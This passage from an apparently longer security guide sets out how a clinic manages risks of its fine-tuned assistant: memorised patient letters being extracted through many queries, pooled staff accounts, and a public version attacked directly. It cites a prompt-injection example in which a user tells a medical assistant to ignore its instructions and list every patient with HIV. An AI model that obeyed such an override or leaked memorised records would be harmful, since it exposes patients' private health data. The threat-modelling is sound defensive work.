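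Exact matching also misses near-copies. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found that 100,000 queries per passage would almost certainly extract 12.3 per cent of the book word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. When they allowed up to five tokens to differ, the share rose to 18.7 per cent. Their method doesn't detect full paraphrases, so the clinic also asks the model directly for a sample of patients' diagnoses and compares its answers with those for patients whose letters weren't used to train it.

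Ordinary sampling may also be a poor model of the attack. Cooper and colleagues cite a decoding method that recovers some low-probability passages with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. An employee limited to a chat window can't choose the decoding method, but someone who copied the weights could, which is another reason to restrict access to the file.

### Choosing the accepted risk

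The 1 per cent limit is a judgement, but the clinic can give reasons for it. A receptionist can already open many patients' records with their own login, though the records system logs each visit. Getting the same information from the model is slower and less reliable, and its main attraction is that it leaves no entry in that log. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would probably require more noise or less training, which would make the drafts worse, and receptionists could still open the records directly.

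The clinic should also consider the combined risk from several accounts. If ten employees pooled theirs, they could make 100,000 queries, which Cooper and colleagues treat as a realistic number for an attacker. The chance of extracting a letter at the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. The clinic considers this collusion unlikely and records that assumption so that somebody can challenge it.

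| Requirement | Owner | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One-patient rule | Practice manager | Staff approve a message without reading it, or a relative reads the patient's email |
| Booking threshold | Head of reception | A new attack causes wrong bookings until someone checks the list |
| Guideline rule | Senior doctor | A guideline is out of date, or the doctor's question repeats a false claim from an email |
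| Email rule | IT manager | Someone using a patient's email account gets an appointment at the wrong time |
| Letter threshold | Records manager | Untested prompts, paraphrases and single facts reveal private details |
| Query limit | IT manager | Several employees pool their accounts |

Owners keep their controls working and repeat the tests, but the medical director accepts the remaining risks in writing, because an IT manager who would have to pay for a stronger control has a reason to call the risk small. The medical director has budget worries too, so before she signs, the clinic asks two patient representatives to comment on the 1 per cent threshold for letters, which they may not find acceptable.

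### Opening the assistant to the public

Suppose the clinic now puts the assistant on its website, where patients can log in and ask it questions themselves. Attackers can then type directly to the model, see its answers and try again at once, and they can reach the tools without going through a member of staff.

The one-patient rule has to change because nobody selects the patient or approves messages. The login now determines which record the tools can read, and the clinic removes the send function, so answers appear only in the patient's window. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a medical assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. That request fails here even if the model follows it, because the record tool can read only the logged-in patient's record.

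The pass-rate threshold for booking no longer works, because a patient can try hundreds of wordings in an evening. The main harm an attacker can do by booking through their own account is hoarding appointments, so the clinic replaces the threshold with a limit of two open bookings per patient, which the booking system enforces.

The guideline rule depended on a doctor who wrote the question and read the draft. The public assistant has no such doctor, so it shows passages from the approved guidelines unchanged and offers an appointment for anything that needs advice on treatment. This makes it much less helpful to someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, but if it did answer, a mistake would go straight to the patient. The email rule can stay as it is.

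The letter threshold changes most. If an attacker obtains 100 accounts with 10,000 queries each, the limit per query must fall from one in a million to one in 100 million to keep the risk at 1 per cent. A stranger also has no easier way to read the letters, so the argument for accepting 1 per cent no longer applies. At an accepted risk of 0.01 per cent, the limit would be one in ten billion, and the gaps for paraphrases and untested prompts would remain.

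The clinic could more simply run the original model on the website and keep the fine-tuned one for staff. It fine-tuned the model so that drafts would read like its doctors' letters, which the public assistant doesn't need to write. With this split, the letter threshold applies only to the internal system, and the query limit on the website protects against cost and overload rather than leaked letters.
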